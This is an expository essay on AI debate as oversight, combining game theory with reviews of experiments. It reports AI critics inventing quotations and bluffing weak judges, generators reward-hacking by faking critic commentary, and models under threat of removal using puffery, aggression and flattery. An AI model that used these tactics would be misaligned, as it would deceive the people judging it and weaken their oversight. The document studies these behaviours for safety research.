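Both sides in a real dispute usually have some good evidence. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, model two agents arguing for different courses of action before a judge who cannot examine everything. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have more often gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views know all the historical cases. The politician knows that 32 cases support one side and eight the other, but not which side has the 32. Each economist submits four cases, which the politician checks, and anyone who submits a false one loses at once. Both can easily find four true cases, so when they do, the politician still does not know which side has the 32.

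But the economist with 32 cases has more to choose from, and the politician can exploit this. In a simplified version, the politician announces a random ranking of all 40 cases, each economist submits one case, and the politician sides with whoever submitted the higher-ranked one. Each economist does best by submitting the highest-ranked case on their own side. Since every case is equally likely to rank highest, the economist with only 8 wins 20 per cent of the time. The ranking has nothing to do with the merits of the cases. Heckett and Conitzer mention a preference for countries whose names have seven letters, which the economist with more evidence is more likely to satisfy.

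Asking for four cases at once makes the imbalance much larger, because 8 cases form only 70 sets of four, while 32 form 35,960. If the politician ranks the sets at random, the weaker side wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The politician can do better still if the economists know each other's evidence. Heckett and Conitzer describe a rule that picks the right side at least 99.99 per cent of the time. The politician randomly marks about one in 220 of the possible sets for each side, and prefers a marked set to an unmarked one. For every pairing of two marked sets, a coin toss decides in advance which side would win. On average the stronger side has about 162 marked sets to choose from, while the weaker side usually has none. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side needs to know which one it is, and can then almost certainly find a marked set that beats it.

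What the sides know about each other also determines how quickly errors fall in general. Let m be the smallest number of submissions available to the side that ought to win, and n the largest number available to the other. If the sides do not know each other's evidence, a random ranking picks the wrong side with a probability of at most

n/(m + n),

and for any such m and n there are situations in which no rule can get the error below n/(2m). With 32 and 8, these figures are 20 and 12.5 per cent. Doubling the stronger side's evidence to 64 cases would lower the first to about 11 per cent. If each side does know what the other can show, a suitable rule makes the error shrink faster than any fixed power of n/m. A hospital therefore has a reason to let proposers see each other's evidence before they choose what to present.

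Finding a perfect rule is much harder than finding a good one. Given a list of the possible situations and what each side could show in them, a computer can quickly work out how often a particular rule fails. But Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule never fails is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems quickly as they grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even writing down a rule can take a lot of work. If the politician recognises 200 historical periods, there are about 65 million sets of four, and the rule has to cover every pairing of these sets.

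These low error rates also depend on the better side having many more arguments to choose from, which is a larger problem for plans. Plan A might have 32 small advantages that system A can prove, while system B can prove only that nobody has tested plan A's backup. That flaw may be serious enough to reject plan A, but if the judge ranks all 33 points at random and each side submits its highest-ranked point, plan A wins 32 times in 33. This rule would also reward proposers for collecting trivial criticisms. When a single flaw can make a plan fail, it makes more sense to let the rival refute a specific claim.

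### Experiments with people

In these models, judges understand any evidence they see and debaters calculate their best strategy, but real people may do neither. An experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), which shares its title with Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper, compared one sender with two. A receiver had to guess whether a colour was blue or red, using information that the senders could make more or less noisy. Two senders revealed more in total than one. The first sender used the noisy option less than a lone sender did, the second tended to match the first, and the receiver earned more. But the two senders revealed less than the theory predicted, which was everything.

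*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested competition between experts in experiments where subjects acting as jurors listened to the experts' statements. It tested competition alone and then with additional institutions, such as penalties. Competition alone made the experts truthful enough for the jurors to improve their decisions, a result game theory had not predicted.

The jurors' own abilities still mattered. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) compared sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects on easy and difficult problems, and found that competing testimony alone did not bring the unsophisticated subjects up to the sophisticated ones' level. A juror who hears two experts disagree has to work out which one to believe, which is harder than the task of Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated judge, who only has to act on proven facts.

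## How a judge should weigh an accusation it cannot check

When system B claims that plan A's weekend switch will lead to more medication errors, the head of IT cannot check the claim in time and can go only on the fact that system B made it. That fact is evidence against plan A only if system B is more likely to make such a claim about a flawed plan than about a sound one.

### How much an accusation is worth

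Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let p be the probability that a plan has a serious flaw before anyone criticises it. The rival accuses a flawed plan with probability a and a sound one with probability b. After an accusation, the probability of a serious flaw is

p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b).

The accusation multiplies the odds of a flaw by a/b. If a and b are equal, the judge's estimate of those odds should not change, however alarming the accusation sounds.

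Suppose 20 out of every 100 plans have a serious flaw. If a rival accuses every plan, an accusation leaves the probability of a serious flaw at 20 per cent. If the rival accuses 90 per cent of flawed plans and 60 per cent of sound ones, it makes 18 true accusations and 48 false ones, so an accusation raises the probability to 18 in 66, or 27 per cent. Its silence lowers the probability to 6 per cent, because it stays silent about 2 flawed plans and 32 sound ones. If it still accused 90 per cent of flawed plans but only 10 per cent of sound ones, it would make 8 false accusations, and an accusation would raise the probability to 69 per cent.

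| Flawed plans accused | Sound plans accused | Chance of a flaw after an accusation | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% | never silent |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

Whether an accusation should change the decision also depends on how much harm the flaw would do and how much more plan B costs. If the head of IT would switch to plan B only when plan A is more likely flawed than not, a 27 per cent chance of a flaw is too low to justify switching. A rival that accuses 90 per cent of flawed plans would have to accuse fewer than 22.5 per cent of sound ones for its accusation alone to change the decision.

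A second accuser strengthens the case only if it reached its view independently. If a system C, with the same 90 and 60 per cent rates, makes the same accusation independently, the probability rises to 36 per cent. If system C is a copy of system B, or repeated what system B wrote, the probability stays close to 27 per cent.

The head of IT cannot treat these rates as fixed. Suppose system B has accused few sound plans, so the head of IT starts rejecting every plan system B accuses. System B could now win more often by accusing sound plans too. If its training rewards winning, false accusations will become more common until the head of IT has no reason to act on any of its accusations.

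### When the judge should ignore both sides

Economists call such claims cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and the listener cannot verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such claims are believable, using the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability regardless, and the company learns nothing from her claim. System B is like Sally in the second case, because it wants the head of IT to think plan A is flawed whether or not the plan is flawed.

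The company may then ignore whatever Sally says. If it does, she might as well talk at random, which makes the company right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin point out that one always exists, since it is "always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless". They consider it absurd when Sally has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. But if she wants the same job whatever the truth is, asking that question leads the company back to ignoring her.

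Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, gives two situations in which every equilibrium is uninformative. In the first, the speaker's and the listener's interests are exactly opposed. In the second, the speaker always wants the same one of two decisions. The second applies to both systems A and B, because each always wants its own plan selected. A zero-sum reward does not create the first, because it sets the systems against each other and not against the judge.

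Hearing from both systems could help in principle. Suppose the head of IT asks each system whether plan A has a serious flaw, acts on the answer if they agree, and rejects both plans if they disagree. If the flaw is real and system B says so, system A gains nothing by denying it, because it loses either way. If plan A is sound, system B likewise gains nothing by lying. Honest answers from both are therefore an equilibrium, provided the head of IT would prefer to reject both plans when the systems disagree. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. In the hospital, the losing system would be honest only because lying made no difference to it, and one mistaken answer would get a good plan rejected.

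Comparisons can also be informative when blanket accusations are not. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and doesn't care which one a customer buys. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, system B may have no reason to lie about which of plan A's two weak points is worse if both complaints would hurt plan A equally. The head of IT would then know where to spend the available time. This too is fragile, since even a slight preference for one complaint could decide which one system B names.

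### A proof about competitive debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, proved a version of the babbling result for debates between AI systems. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and each wants the judge to choose its own. The judge applies Bayes' rule and keeps a running total of the evidence,

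Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B,

where Λ₀ is the weight of everything the judge knew before the debate, including the debaters' initial answers and reasoning. The terms l_A and l_B are the logarithms of the ratio a/b for each debater's messages. A message that is equally likely whichever answer is right has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it adds nothing.

Their Proposition 2.4 says that

V_cop = R₀.

Here R₀ is the judge's lowest possible probability of error without the debate. V_cop is the probability of error with the debate, when the judge uses the best possible decision rule but the debaters reach the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. The two are equal. V_cop cannot be higher than R₀ because the judge can always ignore the debate, and it cannot be lower because the debaters may babble, sending messages that contain no information about the answer.

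Chen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. It shows only that competition does not guarantee an improvement, and they cite experiments in which competitive debate did inform the judge. The paper also ranks a cooperative form of debate above the competitive one, but this part of the theory is less convincing because it assumes that cooperative debaters want to inform the judge, and then compares their best equilibrium with the competitive debaters' worst.

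A judge that follows Bayes' rule does no worse than R₀, but real judges can. Chen and colleagues had language models look for errors in answers written by GPT-4, and scored the models out of 100 with a measure that mainly rewards catching real errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74. When the two debated competitively, with GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge, the score fell to 25. In each of six combinations of models, competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points below the better debater working alone. The transcripts contained fabricated evidence and overconfident claims. The researchers had only instructed these models to compete, but training that rewards winning can also teach critics to bluff.

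In the cooperative version, debaters had instructions to add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and support their claims with quotations, which the system matched against the text. The same two models scored 82, no better than GPT-4o-mini alone but far better than in the competitive debate.

### Why a rival may prefer to be vague

Suppose that system B makes a false accusation. It gains g if the judge believes it and pays a penalty k if someone refutes it, which happens with probability s. The accusation is worth making if

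(1 − s) · g > s · k.

Nobody can refute the claim that plan A gambles with patients' lives, so s is zero and the claim is worth making whenever it has any chance of working. If system B instead writes that the copying tool cannot read a particular record format, system A can test this by running the tool on such a record. If a false claim of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of being refuted, it is worth making only if the penalty is less than a quarter of the gain. Without a penalty, even this claim is worth making, because it succeeds one time in five and system B loses nothing when it fails.

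Vagueness can also be safer for the accuser when the accusation is true. If system B writes that nobody has tested the backup, system A may offer to test it, and the objection disappears. A general complaint about recklessness gives system A nothing specific to fix.

A speaker is sometimes vague because the listener would not believe anything more precise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's, and found that the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies. Farrell and Rabin explain why with the example of Sally, who always wants a company to think her slightly abler than she is. The company could not trust an exact figure for her ability, because she would inflate it. It could trust a broad category if claiming the next one up would land her in a job she couldn't handle. In an example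 from Wolitzky, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker would like the listener to act as if it were 0.1 higher. The most the speaker can credibly report is whether it lies above or below 0.3.

If an outside reviewer slightly overstates every problem, the head of IT might similarly trust it to sort flaws into minor and serious, but not to score them out of 100. System B is too biased for this to help, because it would rate every flaw as serious.

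### What makes an accusation credible

Precision helps because the accused can answer a precise claim even when the judge cannot check it. Suppose the rival that makes 18 true accusations and 48 false ones in every 100 plans has to be specific enough for the accused to refute 80 per cent of the false ones and none of the true ones. About 10 false accusations then survive. If system A has had a fair chance to reply and offers no refutation, the probability of a flaw is 65 per cent instead of 27. The head of IT has to recognise a refutation and give system A time to produce one, but doesn't have to test anything.

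The claim about medication errors is hard to refute because it concerns the future. The head of IT could ask system B to restate it as a claim about the present, for example that the plan sets aside no time to train nurses on the new system. If that were false, system A could disprove it by pointing to the page that covers the training.

A penalty for false claims can prevent babbling. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two speakers with opposed interests who both know how good one option is compared with another, and who each send the decision-maker a report. Speakers face no penalty for telling the truth, but the penalty for a lie grows the further it departs from the truth. The penalty may be the effort of making the lie convincing, or the expected loss of reputation. Some lying remains in every equilibrium. But in the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the decision-maker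 learns the exact truth at least some of the time, and always does when one option is far better than the other. In that case, the penalty for a lie big enough to change the decision would outweigh the speaker's gain from winning.

The speakers in this model randomise between telling the truth and lying. When their reports point to different decisions and neither speaker has an advantage, the decision-maker should side with the more extreme report, because a speaker loses a lot by exaggerating heavily. This would be bad advice for a head of IT whose proposers lose nothing by exaggerating. The model also shows that a judge who investigates personally may do better than one who relies on two opposed parties, when those parties can lie but lose something by doing so. If the parties could prove everything and could not forge evidence, relying on them would always be at least as good as investigating.

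A record of accuracy lets the judge estimate a and b instead of guessing them. The hospital could use earlier contests to work out how often system B accused plans that turned out to be sound. It would need the cases where system B stayed silent as well as those where it made an accusation. The hospital can keep this record even if it clears the proposers' memories between contests to prevent collusion. The record is less useful if the stakes change, since a system that was truthful about small projects may lie about a large one.

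Statements against the critic's own interest deserve more weight for the same reason that silence does in the table. If system B writes that plan A's copying tool is better than its own, the head of IT should probably believe it, because system B would rarely say so if it were false. But the concession has to hurt system B's chances of being chosen. A proposer that has learned that concessions earn trust may praise plan A's layout before making a false accusation about its backup.

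### How AI judges treat criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic. In both conditions, the judge could see the whole problem and answer. The score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

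| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

One of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identify for a gain is that the critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone. In the pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. All five pairings had a model that was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

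The judge must also verify the criticism rather than just summarise it. Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges had worked through the problem themselves when they reached a correct verdict. In the three pairings that gained, judges did so in 78–100 per cent of cases, with or without a critic. Adding a critic lowered the rate from 67–82 per cent to 16–31 per cent for the gpt-oss judge, and from 61–67 per cent to 25–53 per cent for the smallest Qwen judge. The critic seems to have made these two judges less careful.

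Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object rather than invented objections, so b in Bayes' rule was low and the judges had good reason to take an objection seriously. But these critics were free to agree and had no competing answer. A rival proposer would have more reason to object to correct answers, so its objections would deserve less weight.

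Judges who read the full debate did not do measurably better than those who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement. The same may not be true of accusations that only the accused can refute, since the judges in this experiment could check the answers themselves. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the two conditions is also limited. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the two that showed no gain, so it cannot show how much each condition matters.

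### Human judges and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with AI models as judges of claims outside their expertise. Each question offered one true and one false statement about one of ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate. The five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

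Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement from debate is real but modest, since guessing between two statements would give 50 per cent.

Some AI judges became more accurate after the debate and others became less accurate. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this could have been chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief. Among judges with a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent.

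The title overstates the contrast between people and AI models. Most of the uninstructed commercial models were right more than 84 per cent of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the people did. A model instructed to hold a false belief may also keep it because it is following the instruction, rather than because it is hard to persuade.

Human judges tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. In the pooled data from two of the experiments, 61 per cent of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's judgments also helped. When Carro and colleagues treated the answers in small groups as votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the debate with each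 other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it.

Discussion among AI judges could make them less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18 per cent of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

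## What AI critics do when rewarded for winning

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment rarely objected to correct answers, but they had not been trained to win. A critic trained to win can learn from many verdicts which claims persuade the judge, whether or not those claims are true.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate questions about a short story. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. In more recent experiments, the judge sees the whole problem, and one of the systems chooses its own answer, much as a proposer chooses its own plan.

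### Training a critic against a problem-solver

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on scores given by another AI system, the judge. Reward hacking means raising those scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

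The same model writes a solution as the generator, then reads it and writes a short criticism as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles but doesn't change the judge.

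The judge solves about two thirds of such problems correctly on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. In the debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, because the tasks for which people would need debate have no answer key. For comparison, they trained the generator without a critic, and with the correct answers in place of the judge.

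| What decided the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs that differed in word limits or instructions, and compared them with three runs without a critic.

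The difference after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so it was getting better at persuading the judge even as its mathematics got worse. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This is valuable on a task with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

Without a real critic, the generator learned to write fake commentary from the critic or the judge. About 30 per cent of the way through training, such commentary appeared in some 90 per cent of its solutions, and later in almost all of them. In one wrong solution, it added notes in which the critic checks each step and finds no flaws, and the real judge approved the answer. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the hospital, the fake commentary would be like a favourable review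 of plan A that system A had written itself and attached to the plan. The generator did not develop these habits when it faced a real critic.

### Real gaps, quibbles and bluffs

The critic learned two main tactics. One was to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes but sometimes won a few. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

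The reward explains why a critic would quibble with a correct solution. Suppose the judge would give the generator all eight votes if the critic agreed. The critic gets nothing if it agrees. If it quibbles, it gets 0.125 for changing one vote in eight and nothing if the quibble fails, so quibbling never lowers its reward. The critic would have a reason to agree only under a different reward, such as one for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which Kenton and colleagues tried separately.

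Instructions to be fair made no lasting difference. The default instructions described the critic as an "honest broker" with a duty to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. An alternative version asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. A hospital that tells system B to be fair but trains it on a reward for winning should expect its behavior to follow the reward rather than the instruction.

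Two exchanges from the experiment show how similar a true criticism and a false one can look. In the first, the generator has to find the smallest value of an expression, and its answer assumes that a certain sum can be as low as about 3.62. The critic replies that, at this value, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one, so the sum cannot be that low. The judge checks this and rejects the answer. In the second, the generator correctly finds the values that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic objects to the generator's handling of a special case, but the judge works through the algebra and finds nothing wrong.

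In both exchanges the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase it took from its instructions. It sounded confident both times, so the judge could tell the two criticisms apart only by doing some mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge less able to check the critic's claims by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic mainly bluffed against this judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capitals for emphasis. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes.

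The generator could not reply in this version, so an invented quotation was no riskier than a vague insult and probably more convincing.

With the weakened judge, verdicts were more reliable when the generator could reply to the critic than when the critic had the last word. The generator's accuracy nearly matched what it had achieved with the stronger judge and no reply. The replies were often unpleasant, with capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, a reply brought no benefit, since that judge was already judging well enough without one.

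The researchers also tried telling each side to mislead the judge, and training corrected the dishonesty only where honesty earned more reward. A generator told to give wrong answers soon learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. Its opposing generator improved about as much as usual, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

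### The price of a word limit

When Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge favoured long texts, a bias Goel and colleagues also encountered. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They believe that, with current models, a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless such measures restrain it.

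The word limit reduces padding, but it also prevents the critic from explaining the hard-to-explain flaws that worried Kovařík. System B can say in one sentence that nobody has tested the backup, but it would need much more space to show how small delays in several departments could leave the pharmacy without prescriptions on Sunday night.

A preliminary test without a critic also bears on contests in which a judge compares plans. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. Because the test had no critic, it does not show how rivals would behave, but it suggests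 that putting plans side by side gives little protection by itself, and that any protection would have to come from what the critics reveal.

### Why similar experiments disagree

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, another team also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by attacking solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained an error. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct at first and condemn it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

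Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and the team restricted the model's hidden reasoning to leave it room to improve. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it has more to gain from false criticism.

The judge's strength probably matters too. The other team's critic exploited a small judge sooner and more severely than a larger one, and the critic at Google DeepMind also turned to bluffing when its judge was weaker. The experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Pointing out real gaps was a good way to win when the judge could follow the mathematics, with quibbles helping a little, but false criticism worked at least as well as pointing out real gaps when the judge couldn't follow it.

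Solutions can improve even while the judge is being misled, as they did here, if correct ones still win more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 60 per cent of correct solutions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. The generator then wins 40 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent when it is wrong, so it still has a reason to be right. This is acceptable if the debate is only used to train the generator, but much worse if a hospital uses it to choose a plan, because the head of IT would reject most of the sound plans.

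Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in a 2026 experiment by selecting from a large pool of texts. For each problem, it had models write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. It then favoured the texts that did best with the judge. If a solution has rank k among N, where the solution the judge likes most has rank N, the probability that it comes out best in n random draws is

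(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18 per cent chance of selection in ten draws, compared with 2 per cent in one. Reversing the ranking in the same formula makes the most damaging criticisms the most likely to be selected.

The experiment used 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. But favouring the most damaging criticisms, as training a critic to win would do, made almost no further difference on average.

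Stronger criticism helped on five of the ten programming problems. On those five, the critic could compute a counterexample, a specific input for which the program gives the wrong answer. On one problem where no critic found a counterexample, favouring damaging criticism made the selected solutions less accurate.

One of these counterexamples shows how little checking the judge did. The program predicts how many moves a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point in a network. In the test case, the walker starts at a central point with two neighbours, and the program's formula gives 6 moves. A weaker criticism contained the same figure and reported no error, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59 per cent. A stronger criticism claimed that the right figure was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

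The correct figure is 5. The walker takes two moves to visit one neighbour and return. Reaching the other neighbour then takes three more moves on average: two attempts, plus one move back after the failed one. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its own arithmetic was wrong too. The judge had to answer in a single word with no visible reasoning, and it accepted a specific number that it had no space to check.

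Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not train alongside the generator was no better than having no critic. This may be because a generator can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss over a long training run, but has little opportunity to do so when an answer is selected from 50 existing solutions. A critic also cannot learn through selection to use a trick that works on every problem, such as inventing quotations. Experiments that use selection may therefore understate both the benefit and the harm of training critics to win.

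Arcadia Alignment considers its result inconclusive because the experiment used few problems and produced noisy estimates. Critics were also forbidden to concede, so the experiment could not show whether they would have. According to a follow-up comment, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary criticisms helped considerably, while picking out the harshest one usually added little. For the hospital, this would favour reading several ordinary reviews over looking for the most damning one.

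### Competing proposals under threat of removal

In all of these experiments, the critic has no solution of its own to promote. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a contest between plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debated as a group. In each round, every model read the discussion so far and wrote a proposal. The researchers told the models that only one could win, that the evaluator would adopt the winner's proposal, and that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. A comparison group debated without this threat.

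The tasks were difficult factual questions, open research questions that call for a research proposal, and short persuasive essays. Another language model read each answer and followed a detailed rubric to score it for four kinds of behaviour:

- **Puffery** is exaggerated and unverifiable praise of one's own proposal or abilities.
- **Aggressiveness** is belittling, mocking or insulting opponents personally instead of addressing their arguments.
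- **Incendiary tone** is alarmist language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency.
- **Sycophancy** is flattery of the judge or the other participants.

Together these make up the over-competition score. For factual questions, the table gives the share of correct answers. For the other two tasks, it gives factuality, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer's claims matched evidence from a web search.

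| Task and measure | No threat | Threat of removal | Threat, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

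The threat had a much larger effect on the two open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the lack of a correct answer leaves more room for such behaviour, which would be a problem for contests between plans. Puffery was the most common form, followed by incendiary tone and aggressiveness, so the models exaggerated their own merits more than they insulted their rivals. Ma and colleagues describe the drift away from the topic as consistent, but under the threat it became more common in the essays and less common in the research proposals.

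After each round, the fair judge scored every proposal on qualities such as correctness and clarity and advised how to improve it. This feedback reduced the over-competition score on all three tasks and made the open-ended answers more factual, but it halved the models' accuracy on factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the models converge and discouraged the speculation that hard searches require. A biased judge, which favoured certain models whatever they wrote, mainly increased flattery.

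When the models instead voted for the worst proposal, the over-competition score also fell. But as the group eliminated members over successive rounds, the votes contained more aggression and scapegoating, in which a model criticises a rival to protect itself.

On every task, the over-competition score under threat was lower in groups of ten than in groups of four. This fits the theory that each proposer gains less from an attack when there are more rivals. But the larger groups also included six additional models, some of them more restrained, so the number of rivals may not be the reason.

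These scores measure tone and exaggeration, not whether a criticism is true. System B would score zero for aggressiveness whether it calmly pointed out that nobody had tested the backup or calmly lied about the backup. The study did not count the flaws that the models found, so a rise in the score does not show that they exposed fewer real ones.

The models also had nothing to gain or lose, because no reward changed them afterwards. They were responding to a dramatic prompt that combined a single prize with the threat of removal, so the study cannot show which of the two influenced them. Their responses may reflect how such contests go in the stories and arguments they learned from. Training could make them more aggressive if aggression won, or more factual if the judge checked their claims. The honest-broker experiment shows that prompted behaviour may not persist after training on a different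 incentive.

Only the research questions in this study called for anything like a plan, and no system carried out the proposals. The mathematics and programming experiments trained or selected critics to win, but those critics had no competing solution. None of these studies trained proposers that each had a plan to defend and then checked which of their criticisms were true.

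## How criticising a plan differs from debating a question with a fixed answer

The mathematics and programming problems in the training experiments had fixed answers. If a question has two possible answers and exactly one is right, refuting one establishes the other. A debater that attacks the wrong answer therefore helps the judge whatever its motives, and researchers can later count how often the judge was right. But when the head of IT chooses between plans A and B, exposing a flaw in one plan does not show that the other is good, and there may be no answer key to check the choice against.

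### What a limited judge can settle

The main theoretical result of Irving and colleagues concerns yes-or-no questions. They replace the human judge with a computer program that has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system hands this judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the problems known as NP, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. With two opposed debaters and enough turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The answer is yes if

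∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

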